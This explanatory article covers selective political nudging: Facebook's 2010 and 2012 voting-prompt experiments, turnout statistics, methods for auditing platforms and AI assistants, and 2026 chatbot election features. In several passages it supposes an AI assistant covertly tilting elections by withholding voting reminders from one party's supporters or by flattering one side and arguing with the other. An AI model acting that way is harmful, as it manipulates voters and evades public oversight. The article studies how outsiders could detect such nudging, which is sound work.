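# Detecting selective political nudging by AI assistants and online platforms

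## What selective political nudging is and how it could be measured

Selective political nudging means giving supporters of one party or candidate a prompt that the other side's supporters do not get, or get in a different form. The prompt may be a reminder to vote or a particular way of wording an answer about politics. Any service that personalizes what it shows users could do this, including social networks, search engines and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers want to know how many votes it could shift and whether anyone outside the company could detect it.

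The best-known description of selective political nudging is *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, a 2014 New Republic article by Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook had shown a voting prompt to tens of millions of Americans, and the researchers involved credited it with about 340,000 votes. They had chosen at random which users would not get the prompt. Zittrain asked readers to imagine that Mark Zuckerberg swings a close election to his favourite candidate by withholding the prompt from users unsympathetic to his views instead of from a random group. Facebook could identify these users because it can predict party affiliation from the pages people "like". Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

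Much of the essay explains why nobody would notice selective nudging. When Google blacked out its home page logo in January 2012 to protest against a copyright bill, everyone could see it, but a news feed has no standard version for users to compare with their own. The people with the best reason to complain are those who never got the prompt, and they may not know it exists. Zittrain thought the main restraint on companies was the fear that angry users would leave, but that fear only works if somebody finds out.

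He did not want a law against it. The First Amendment protects a company's choices about what to present, and he thought it especially unwise for the state to interfere with information that nobody claims is false. He proposed instead that companies become "information fiduciaries", an idea championed by Jack Balkin of Yale Law School. Like a doctor or lawyer, an information fiduciary holds sensitive facts about people and accepts a duty not to use them for outside purposes. It would give up any personalisation that serves its own ideological goals. It might keep an automatic audit trail of new uses of personal data, and it would let users turn off personalisation in their feed. Joining could be voluntary, with tax breaks or legal immunities as incentives.

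The voluntary part looks weak. A company that meant to tilt an election in secret could sign up and do it anyway, unless somebody read the audit trail, and Zittrain did not say who would. The switch is more useful, but limited. A user might find that a voting prompt appears when she turns personalisation off, but she could not tell whether it had been kept from her because of her politics, age or address.

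### Reminders and framing

A selective nudge is a reminder, prompt or framing that a system gives more often, or in a different form, to one side's supporters than to the other's. A user's leaning is the side they are likely to support, whether they have stated it or the system has inferred it. Exposure is what the system showed a user, not what the user did afterwards.

Reminders affect who votes, while framing affects which candidate people vote for, for example by stressing one candidate's strengths or leaving out an inconvenient fact. A reminder that brings one extra supporter to the polls adds one vote to a candidate's lead. Framing that converts one of the rival's voters adds two, because the rival also loses a vote. Anyone who reads a slanted answer carefully has a chance of spotting the slant. Reading the messages in a one-sided reminder campaign wouldn't reveal the bias, because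 they are all true, polite and nonpartisan, and the bias is only in who receives them.

Slant is also different from selectivity. In a June 2026 comparison of the companies' election plans, Tim Bernard cited a San Francisco Standard report that the chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would readily endorse candidates. An endorsement that every user gets may well move votes, but it is not a selective nudge, and a test that compares users with each other will miss it.

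Users often tell an assistant their political leaning. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, went through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher on the social effects of AI, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that pushes people further the way they already lean. Its framing would then vary with the user's leaning, even if nobody had planned it. Flattering everybody's views equally has no obvious effect on the margin between the parties, but a chatbot would favour one side if it flattered Democrats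 and argued with Republicans.

### Unequal exposure without targeting

If an auditor finds that a voting reminder reached more of one party's supporters than the other's, the cause could be deliberate targeting by political leaning or a rule with no political content. For example, an engineer might release the reminder on one kind of phone first, or limit it to states whose registration deadline is near. If the parties' supporters differ in their phones or home states, their exposure will differ too.

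The election data that several AI companies used in 2026 are a possible real example of selective nudging. The nonprofit Democracy Works (2026) compiles the data and covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. An assistant that relies on these data may give residents of very small towns less information about their local elections. Because rural America votes heavily Republican, this gap could affect Republican voters more, even if nobody intended it to.

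A company can also treat every user identically and still help one side, if that side's supporters use the product more. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's account of a Pew Research Center survey that October, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. In a hypothetical example, two parties have 100,000 supporters each, and 70% of the first party's supporters are under 50, compared with 50% of the second's. At Pew's rates, 7,700 + 1,200 = 8,900 of the first party's supporters would use a chatbot for election information, and 5,500 + 2,000 = 7,500 of the second's. Sending all these users the same reminder would reach 1,400 more supporters of the first party than of the second.

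An extra reminder to vote has the same effect on turnout and the election result whether malice or a phone update caused it, but the cause matters a great deal in deciding what to do about the company.

Some of these explanations are easy to tell apart. If the auditor counts only people who use the product, and both parties' supporters get the reminder at the same rate, then the imbalance comes from who uses it. If the rates differ, the auditor can compare users of opposite leaning who share a phone type, an age group and a state. If the gap remains, this suggests that it is due to leaning or something closely tied to it. Even if the gap disappears, the company may have meant to favour one party, because it could have chosen states or postcodes for their politics. Exposure data can't show the reason for the rule, so the auditor would need to learn it from people or documents inside the company.

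Testing profiles at different times can also make a comparison misleading. Johnson recalled that ChatGPT had earlier flatly refused to discuss politics with him. An auditor who tested a Republican profile before a change in that behavior and a Democratic profile after it would record a large political difference caused by a software update.

### How researchers measure an effect on turnout

A randomised experiment can measure how much a reminder changes turnout. Researchers take a large list of registered voters, pick at random who gets the message, and compare the two groups' turnout after the election. In the United States, they can do this using public state records, which show who voted but not for whom. Because the groups were formed at random, a difference larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the message.

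Without the random draw, the comparison is weak evidence of an effect. Democracy Works, in *TurboVote User Turnout Surged Past National Average in 2024*, reported that users of TurboVote, its election-reminder service, voted at a higher rate than the country overall. But people who sign up for election reminders already intend to vote, and many would have voted without them. Democracy Works also warned that matching users to voter files sometimes produces wrong or missing matches. This does limited harm in a randomised experiment. If the matching misses one voter in ten in both groups, it shrinks the measured effect by a tenth but does not create an effect where there is none.

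Researchers report the turnout effect in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 50.8% is 0.8 percentage points, but a 1.6 percent increase in the number of voters. Press reports regularly mix up the two.

Many people never open the message, which raises the question of whom to count. The intent-to-treat effect counts everyone assigned to get the message, including those who never saw it:

intent-to-treat effect = turnout of everyone assigned the message − turnout of everyone assigned no message

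Suppose researchers assign a reminder to 100,000 people and 40,000 of them open it. Turnout is 50.8% among all 100,000 and 50.0% in the comparison group, so the intent-to-treat effect is 0.8 percentage points, or 800 extra votes. If an unopened reminder does nothing, all 800 votes came from the 40,000 who opened it, and the effect on them was 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 percentage points. Comparing openers with non-openers directly would give the wrong figure, because people who open messages about elections were already more likely to vote. Anyone who uses a published effect to estimate votes has to know which of the two effects it is. Applying the 2-point effect to all 100,000 people would give 2,000 votes, 2.5 times the actual number.

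Companies can run the same experiment on their own products by withholding a message from a randomly chosen set of users, called a holdout group, to measure the message's effect. A user who gets no reminder cannot tell whether they were placed in a holdout group or excluded for their politics. The difference is visible only in data on many users, because random selection leaves out supporters of both parties at about the same rate.

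Effects on turnout are usually small, so detecting them takes very large samples. With turnout near 50%, an experiment needs roughly 245,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of 0.4 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Differences in exposure can be far easier to detect. If a platform shows a reminder to 30% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's, a sample of about 300 people from each party gives the same 80% chance of detecting the gap. So it makes sense for an auditor to test for unequal treatment and to estimate the likely effect on votes from experiments others have run.

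Auditors can look for selective political nudging in four main ways. A volunteer panel consists of real users who let researchers record what a system shows them. Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are fake users with different identities, and the auditor logs how the system treats each one. Paired prompts are two chatbot requests that are identical except for one political detail, so if the responses still differ after many repetitions, the auditor can trace the difference to that detail. A data access mandate legally requires a company to give regulators or approved researchers its internal records.

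None of the four measures how people vote. Because the ballot is secret, even researchers who run a randomised experiment on framing cannot get the result from public records and have to ask people whom they support.

### AI assistants in the 2026 midterms

In Pew's mid-October survey of 5,273 people, 8% of U.S. adults said they used a chatbot for any information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Forty percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, each about 3% of all adults.

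An AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults three weeks earlier gave higher figures. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The wording probably explains much of the gap. AP-NORC counted people who only planned to use AI, and it asked about AI in general, which some respondents may have taken to include the AI summaries in search results. Together, the two polls can only narrow the share to between 3% and 12%.

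Those figures are an upper limit on what an assistant can do if it only answers questions, but it could send an unprompted message to anyone who uses the product. About half of American adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them daily.

The features that the companies announced for the 2026 midterms give voting information only when users ask for it. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now had information from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and voting locations across the United States. OpenAI had said earlier that this information would appear "when people ask about those topics". It also barred political advertising from its platform. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) said that its assistant Claude would show a banner pointing to TurboVote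 when a user asked about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot. At Google, Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, described tools in Search and the Gemini app that show polling locations and deadlines, using data partly from Democracy Works. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that judged nearly a third of the AI answers it examined incomplete or outdated.

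OpenAI draws the data in through a software connection, whereas Anthropic's banner is added to Claude's usual answer and sends the user elsewhere (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). An auditor can easily count banners because each is either there or not. The system that decides whether a question is about voting could still introduce selectivity if it recognised the phrasing typical of one party's supporters more reliably than the other's. The effects might outlast the conversation, since a user who follows the banner and signs up with TurboVote gets reminders from then on. TurboVote sent 13.5 million reminders for the 2026 midterms.

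Some assistants already start conversations. In September 2025 OpenAI gave some paying customers a feature called Pulse. It sends five to ten cards a day on subjects drawn from the user's earlier chats, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI called it a first step towards an assistant that makes progress on a user's behalf without being asked, and said it was exploring ways to deliver things at the right moment of the day. A card about polling hours, sent to someone who had spent an evening asking ChatGPT about his ballot, would fit that description. Such cards would go mostly to people who talk about politics with ChatGPT, so exposure could be lopsided even if political leaning played no part in choosing who received them.

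These announcements, polls and news reports contain no documented case of an assistant sending voting reminders unasked in 2026, or of an assistant nudging selectively in either form. That is weak evidence that neither happened, because a personalised card appears on one person's screen, and people who did not get one would have had no reason to expect it.

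## Facebook's Election Day messages of 2010 and 2012

The voting prompt behind Zittrain's scenario was part of a randomised experiment, which Facebook repeated in a new form two years later. On November 2, 2010, the day of the midterm elections, Facebook and researchers from the University of California, San Diego randomly divided the American adults who visited the site into three groups. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes what each group saw. The largest group, of 60,055,176 users, got a box at the top of the news feed with a reminder to vote, a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and a count of the people who had pressed it. The box also included up to six profile pictures of friends who had pressed the button. Another 611,044 users got the same box without the pictures, and 613,096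 got no box.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who got the box with friends' faces than among users who got no message. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, was 0.17 points. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the data are consistent with an effect between roughly 0.06 and 0.72 points.

For the box without faces, the difference was 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.28. The data would therefore also fit a bare reminder that raised turnout by half a point, which is more than the estimate for the box with faces. Comparing the two boxes directly gives better evidence for the effect of the faces. Turnout was 0.39 points higher with faces than without them, again with a standard error of 0.17.

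These margins are wide for an experiment on 61 million people because the researchers could check the voting records of only about a tenth of them, and because the precision depends mostly on the smallest groups. If users in all three groups were equally easy to find in the records, only about 63,000 of those who got no box were in the turnout comparison. With a standard error of 0.17 points, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.48 points or larger.

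### Where the 340,000 votes come from

To learn who had voted, the researchers had to match Facebook users to public voter files, but Facebook did not want anyone to link named users to their voting history. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to avoid this. The researchers collected the voter files of 13 states and turned each person's name and birth date into a scrambled number, which they used to sort people into groups of about five. They gave Facebook only the number of voters in each group. Facebook sorted its users by the same rule and assigned each user their group's voter count. After dozens of rounds with new groups, a user whose groups consistently had above-average turnout was probably a voter. The method classified voters and abstainers correctly about 95% of the time.

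The matching linked 6,338,882 users, about one in three in those states, to the voter file. A registered voter listed as Bob on Facebook and Robert in the voter file would not match. Young users were also harder to match, probably because fewer of them were registered.

Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million users gives 234,000 votes, but Bond and colleagues put the direct effect at only about 60,000. They counted only the matched users, of whom about 6.2 million had got the box with faces, and scaled the result up to the whole country. The 13 states had about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the calculation is:

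0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000 votes

This assumes that the message had no effect on turnout among people the researchers failed to match. That is reasonable for people who weren't registered, since most of them couldn't have voted that day. The assumption is too strict for Bob, so the estimate may be low. The uncertainty in the 0.39 matters more, because under the same formula it gives a range of about 9,000 to 112,000 votes.

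The other 280,000 of the 340,000 votes are an estimate of how many people voted because a close friend had got the message.

### The 2012 replication

Facebook ran the second experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reported the results more than four years later. The design separated two ways of delivering the message. One was a banner much like the 2010 box, with a polling-place link, a button and up to four friends who had said they were voting. The other was ordinary-looking news feed posts saying that particular friends had voted. Facebook assigned 96% of users to both, 2% to the banner only, 1% to the posts only and 1% to neither.

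Facebook sent a phone notification to some of the users assigned to the banner, which led some of them to open Facebook when they otherwise would not have. Among people who logged in that day, the groups were therefore no longer alike and differed noticeably in age. To keep the comparison fair, Jones and colleagues included all 15,060,897 users whom they had matched to voter files, although about a third never logged in on Election Day, so their result is an intent-to-treat effect.

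Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to both messages and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. The difference of 0.17 points has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.40, which includes zero. The researchers then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. Past voting predicts future voting well, so the adjustment removes much of the noise and corrects for any imbalance in the number of habitual voters that arose by chance between the groups. The estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

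Such adjustments are standard, but the conclusion here depends on one, so I would not put much weight on the 2012 result by itself.

 

The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. If the messages had no effect on people who stayed off Facebook that day, the 2012 effect on those who logged in was about 0.35 points, close to the 0.39 of 2010. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.37 points, with an interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.6. The 2012 data could not show which message caused the effect. The estimates were 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the posts, and neither was clearly different from zero.

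Jones and colleagues converted the 0.24 points into votes with the 2010 formula. In 2012, 14.5 million matched users were assigned a message, so the direct effect was 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40, or about 90,000 votes. This was more than in 2010 because Facebook had grown. They estimated another 180,000 votes through close friends, for a total of 270,000.

### Votes through friends

In both years, most of the estimated extra votes came from friends of the people who got the message, and this is the least certain part of the totals.

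The method works because users' friends were randomly assigned to get the message or not. In 2010, Bond and colleagues compared people whose friend had got the box with faces to people whose friend had got nothing. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook and called the top fifth "close friends", about ten per user. For each close friend who got the message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Across a user's close friends, the effect added up to 1.8 points, or 282,000 votes nationally.

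The usual formulas for uncertainty don't work here, because the same person is a friend of many others and appears in the data many times. Bond and colleagues used a simulation. They kept the friendships and voting records fixed, randomly reshuffled who had received the message, and recalculated the friend effect. After many reshuffles, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so chance alone would rarely produce the observed 0.224. But that range equals about 200,000 votes in either direction. If the real estimate is about as noisy as the simulated ones, the true number of votes could be anywhere from roughly 80,000 to 480,000, compared with the estimate of 280,000.

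Statisticians later found a mistake in this test. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, point out that leaving the voting records unchanged assumes that the message had no effect on the people who got it, which Bond and colleagues had already shown to be false. In *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015), Athey, Eckles and Imbens gave an example in which a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about 16% of the time. In their example, though, the treatment changed the behaviour of every person who got it, an effect of 100 percentage points. Facebook's message had an effect of 0.39 percentage points, so the mistake probably made little difference to the 2010 result.

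The definition of a close friend is a bigger worry. Bond and colleagues write that they set the boundary "arbitrarily", but it includes exactly the two deciles of friendships in which the effect on voting was statistically significant. If they chose the boundary after seeing that pattern, the estimate is probably too high.

The step from one friend to ten is also a large extrapolation. Because 98% of users got the box with faces, nearly all of a typical user's close friends got it too. In effect, the experiment compared people with ten such friends to people with nine. The total of 280,000 assumes that each of the ten friends adds the same amount, although hardly anyone in the data had only one or two such friends. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) raises the same problem with an experiment in Kenya that gave cash to half the households in some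 villages and to nobody in others. It is unclear, according to the paper, whether such an experiment can show what would happen if the share of households given cash went from none to all.

The 2012 analysis fixed the mistake in the test by accounting for each person's own messages, and it again found a friend effect. Each close friend assigned the banner raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, while 99% of the reshuffled results lay between −0.09 and 0.07, which supports the idea that the effect spreads. But the effect per friend was less than half as large as in 2010, even though the researchers now counted only the closest tenth of friendships, about five per user, and the 2010 data had suggested that closer friends matter more. Counting friends who never logged in explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

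The news feed posts had no detectable effect on the friends of those who got them. Jones and colleagues mention that this may be because the posts, unlike the banner, had no button. A user who pressed the banner's button could appear in friends' banners and feeds, so the message could spread through Facebook as well as through conversation.

Friendships would also reduce the advantage of reminding only one side to vote. If a company reminded only Democrats, some of the extra votes would come from their Republican friends. This effect might be small because, as Taylor and Eckles note, people with similar politics may be more likely to become friends.

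### What an outsider could have seen

Facebook could detect an effect of less than half a percentage point because it had decided at random who got the message and had kept the list. It also knew who had logged in. Outsiders could get the voting records, but without the list they could not separate voters who had been assigned the message from those who had not.

Nobody could have separated the message's effect on election results from everything else that changed between the 2006 and 2010 midterms. The estimated 340,000 votes it added were 0.14% of the voting-age population, while turnout rose by 0.6 points over those four years. Individual users could not have noticed much either. Someone who got the box without friends' faces might have assumed that no friends had voted yet.

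A volunteer panel could have done better by looking at exposure to the message instead of votes. Suppose 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans had recorded their news feeds on Election Day 2010. With a random 1% holdout, about ten people on each side would not have seen the message. If Facebook had withheld it from a tenth of Republicans, about 100 of them would not have seen it, and the gap would have been obvious. The panel would have had to be set up before Election Day, because the message was gone the next day.

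Facebook could have settled the question for 2010 more easily by publishing how many likely supporters of each party were in the holdout group. For 2012, the same counts would not have been enough, because many people did not get what Facebook had assigned them.

### Uneven display

In *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (Mother Jones, 2014), the journalist Micah Sifry described the problems of 2012. Some users saw the button only late in the afternoon, and others pressed it but never saw anything about friends voting. Michael Buckley, a Facebook vice president, said many users had not seen it at all because of software bugs, because they were in the control group, or because they had logged in at the wrong time of day. According to Sifry, the bugs might have kept the button off millions of pages. Buckley insisted that the button's distribution had been entirely random.

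The holdout was random, but it is hard to see how Buckley could be so sure about the bugs. A bug usually affects a particular phone, browser or version of an app, whose users may lean toward one party. This hardly matters for measuring turnout, since a bug, like a failed match to the voter file, only weakens the measured effect. But it matters a lot for fairness, because the assignments could be balanced between the parties while the messages that reached people were not. An auditor would therefore need the delivery records as well.

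Sifry and his colleagues had asked Facebook for details for two years and had received silence or vague promises. UC San Diego's *Poked to vote* had publicly mentioned a control group in January 2013, but outsiders had no information about who had not seen the button or why.

Sifry reported that in another experiment the same autumn, Facebook had moved news stories shared by friends to the top of 1.9 million users' feeds without telling them. In a survey afterwards, self-reported turnout among occasional users rose from 64% to more than 67%. A three-point effect would be about eight times that of the voting message, but people often say they voted when they didn't, so the figure is weak evidence. The experiment became known because a Facebook data scientist had described it in public talks.

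The button would not have been politically neutral even if Facebook had delivered it flawlessly. Sifry noted that Facebook's users leaned Democratic, so an evenly applied reminder probably brought out more Obama voters than Romney voters. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) suggests that the 2010 experiment could have changed a close result in Vermont, but this is unlikely in all but the tightest races. Vermont has about 0.2% of the US population, so its share of 340,000 votes would be about 700, and the margin would change only by the difference between the parties within those 700.

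Facebook said that it would run no experiments with the button in the 2014 midterms and that almost every adult user in the United States would see it. Buckley called the effort "neutral" in *Facebook has its own get out the vote message* (2014), a New York Times blog post, and Facebook said it had already shown the button to everyone on the site in 10 national elections that year. Showing a reminder to everyone removes the suspicion about who is left out, but without a control group the company can no longer measure the effect in the same way.

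*Facebook's Voter Button decided an election* (Grassegger, 2018) investigated Iceland's parliamentary election of October 2017, when users again reported that the button was displayed unevenly. A lawyer at the country's media regulator saw the button and asked on Facebook whether everyone had got it. Her boss, Elfa Ýr Gylfadóttir, had not, but Gylfadóttir's husband had. Gylfadóttir asked everyone she met that day and found that some had seen the button, at different times, and others had not seen it.

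Her inquiry showed that the display was uneven, but not whether it favoured a party. To find that out, she would have needed to record the political leaning, phone, app version and login time of several hundred people. Facebook blamed notification settings and old versions of its app, which is plausible. But when Grassegger asked who had been shown the button, the company said this information was not available for any country. Despite the article's title, Grassegger did not show that the button had decided an election, and he acknowledged that nobody could tell who had gained from it without more information from Facebook.

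Antonio Martínez, a former Facebook project manager, told him he had heard from co-workers in 2012 that developers were unsure whether to show the button on iPhones. The developers worried that this alone could bias the result, because iPhone users tended to be more urban and liberal.

Barrett and Kreiss (2019, *Platform transience*) later tried to reconstruct the button's history from company posts, news reports and screenshots. Screenshots from nine countries between 2014 and 2016 differed in wording, layout and privacy notices. Barrett and Kreiss could not identify all the places where Facebook had used the button after 2014, or how it had chosen who would see it. They advise platform researchers to take dated screenshots and save pages to a public web archive while the pages are still online.

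## What texts, mailings and digital ads do to turnout

Few platforms have publicly tested their own voting prompts, as Facebook did. Most of what researchers know about reminders comes from campaigns and nonprofits, which have run hundreds of randomised experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and text messages since the late 1990s. The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber collected these experiments, including many unpublished ones, for their book *Get Out the Vote* (2019). *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, by Mann and Haenschen, reanalyses 240 American experiments from this collection to see how much the effects depend on the kind of election.

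The high-salience category, for elections that get wide public attention, included every midterm and presidential general election. All other elections, such as primaries, local elections and run-offs, counted as low-salience. Researchers often run their experiments in low-salience elections because the effects are larger there, so a smaller sample can detect them. Campaigns then apply the results to high-salience elections, where they don't hold.

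The table gives the average intent-to-treat effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Message | Low-salience elections | High-salience elections |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from strangers | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.79), 6 experiments | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39), 4 experiments |
| Texts from organisations people had signed up with | 2.90 (−10.25 to 16.05), 1 experiment | 0.68 (−0.05 to 1.41), 8 experiments |
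| Ordinary mail | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.66), 47 experiments | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43), 38 experiments |
| Social-pressure mail | 2.45 (1.67 to 3.23), 15 experiments | 1.38 (0.31 to 2.45), 5 experiments |

Social-pressure mail, which reminds people that whether they vote is a matter of public record, works about five times as well as ordinary mail. For texts from organisations people had signed up with, the estimated effect is 0.68, with an interval from −0.05 to 1.41, so the data don't rule out that these texts had no effect. The main article omits the minus sign from the lower end, but Mann and Haenschen's *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience* includes it, which must be right because 0.68 is halfway between −0.05 and 1.41.

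Researchers tend to report the effect of doorstep visits and phone calls only on the people who answered, which usually makes these methods look much stronger than texts, mailings and digital ads. In high-salience elections, a visit raised turnout by 3.05 points among people who came to the door. Canvassers typically reach 25% to 30% of the people on their list, so the average effect across the whole list (the intent-to-treat effect) is 0.8 to 0.9 points. Volunteer callers reach perhaps one person in ten, so their effect across the list is about 0.25 points, roughly the same as that of a text from a stranger.

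### Why the effects shrink in big elections

People who stay home even for a presidential election are hard to mobilize. Mann and Haenschen note that they tend to know and care less about politics and feel less of a duty to vote. The people whom a reminder could easily bring out for a local election are already voting in the presidential one.

The other reason is competition from other messages. An experiment measures what a message adds to everything else the control group receives. In a low-profile local election, that message may be the only one a voter gets, but in a presidential election, voters in both groups may already have received eleven others.

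Mann and Haenschen put the overall drop at 33% to 76%, depending on the type of contact. The 76% appears to come from texts by organisations people had signed up with. The only low-salience experiment on those texts has an interval 26 points wide, so the 76% means very little. Without it, the range is 33% to 62%. Of the four kinds of message in the table, only texts from strangers show a drop clearly larger than chance would produce. For both kinds of mail, the errors in the high- and low-salience averages are large enough that the true effects could be the same.

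### Weak points in the averages

The 0.22 estimate for texts from strangers comes from four experiments, all from the 2016 presidential election. One of them, run in seven states, accounts for two-thirds of the weight, and its own interval includes zero.

The eight experiments behind the 0.68-point figure produced estimates from −0.32 to 10.86 points. When results vary this much, Mann and Haenschen's method gives small experiments more weight than they would get based on precision alone. Dale and Strauss's *Don't Forget to Vote*, a test on 8,053 people in 2006, found an effect of about 3 points and contributes 0.27 of the 0.68 points. Weighting the eight experiments by precision alone gives about 0.43 points.

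There is also very little evidence from presidential years, which supplied only 40 of the 240 experiments. Sixteen of those tested ordinary mail and found an average effect of 0.05 points (interval −0.24 to 0.33), compared with 0.43 points in midterms. Mann and Haenschen suspect that other presidential-year experiments that found no effect went unpublished, and that all the estimates for those years are too high. The letter-writing group Vote Forward reports in *2024 General Election* that it tested all 53 of its get-out-the-vote letter campaigns that year with randomised experiments, and warns that effects in presidential years are getting harder to produce or measure.

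Missing results could bias the averages in either direction. Journals often reject experiments that find no effect, which makes the published effects look too large. But political organisations have a reason to hide their best tactics from competitors, which would bias the averages downward. Green and Gerber's efforts to obtain unpublished reports help with both problems, though nobody knows how much is still missing.

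### Larger experiments with texts and email

The best check on the 0.22-point estimate comes from the 2018 midterms, after Green and Gerber assembled their collection. Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilises voters, texted 12.7 million people of colour and unmarried women who had had no previous contact with it. Mann and Haenschen, in *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, report an average effect of 0.26 points on the people encouraged to vote in person. A later paper on Vote.org's 2018 texts, covering 7.1 million people, reports an effect of 0.25 points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Together with the 2016 experiments, these results make an effect of about a quarter of a point fairly secure, although the two 2018 results are not independent.

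Vote.org had bought the phone numbers from a data vendor, so some texts went to the wrong person. Excluding the doubtful numbers and the messages that only encouraged early voting raised the estimate to 0.42 points.

The evidence that wording matters is mixed. In one test, a text saying that voting records are public raised turnout by 0.50 points, compared with 0.11 for Vote.org's standard reminder. But the standard reminder raised turnout by 0.10, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.50 points in four different tests, so a good part of the variation must come from the place, the recipients or chance. In four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters, texts raised turnout by 0.74 points on average, and Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues generally found no significant differences between wordings. Asking people to set a calendar reminder had no significant effect in the American in-person test.

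Vote.org's texts also did not raise turnout among people who were already likely to vote (a predicted chance of 70% to 80%). Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, in *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders*, found a similar pattern in Sweden. Before the 2019 European Parliament election, they sent a single text to 250,000 people chosen at random from about 3.2 million. Turnout rose by 0.3 percentage points (interval 0.13 to 0.48), and by about twice as much among people whose predicted chance of voting was below 40%. A reminder sent to everybody would therefore tend to help the party whose supporters vote less regularly.

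The Swedish researchers could also see who lived together and who worked together. Each text raised turnout among the recipient's household members by an estimated 0.15 points, but the interval (−0.03 to 0.34) includes zero. Colleagues were unaffected. The researchers were surprised to find that turnout among household members who were unlikely to vote fell by 0.9 points for each person they lived with who got the text at midday. Lindgren and colleagues suggest that the text led some committed voters to vote early and alone instead of taking a partner or relative along on election day. They had no data on early voting to test this and call it speculation.

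In the 2020 presidential election, the nonprofit VoteAmerica sent up to five texts each to 11.9 million people in 18 states. Firestone, Lauv and colleagues, in *VoteAmerica’s November 2020 cold SMS program encouraging in-person voting*, found no significant effect on turnout, either overall or among people with a low, medium or high chance of voting. This is weaker evidence than the size of the programme suggests, because VoteAmerica wanted to reach as many people as possible and kept only 132,327 in the control group. With so few, a simple comparison has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 percentage points.

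Email raises turnout less than texting does. In thirteen experiments with political campaigns, emails had essentially no effect on registration or turnout. Emails from a local election official did raise turnout slightly, perhaps because recipients pay more attention to a sender they trust. In VoteAmerica's *2018 Absentee Recruitment Experiment Using SMS and Email Contact*, a few emails and texts to about 106,000 people in eight states made no significant difference to turnout. More than 70% of these people voted, which left few non-voters to mobilise, and the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 percentage points or more.

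### An advertising campaign that moved two sides differently

All the messages so far encouraged people to vote without favouring a candidate. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an openly partisan campaign. In the eight months before the 2020 election, Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and the ad network Outbrain in five battleground states. Acronym aimed them at voters to whom a statistical model gave a Trump support score between 30 and 70 out of 100, and withheld them from a randomly chosen comparison group.

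The analysis covers 1,711,547 people assigned to the ads and 287,735 in the holdout group. On average, the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12), which is indistinguishable from zero. But turnout rose by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2) among people who leaned towards Biden (scores of 30 to 40) and fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among people who leaned towards Trump (scores of 60 to 70).

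The fall among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is better but not strong. The 0.7-point gap has a p-value of 0.036, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump support score after seeing early voting data but before getting the final turnout figures. An analysis across the whole range of scores gave a slightly larger difference.

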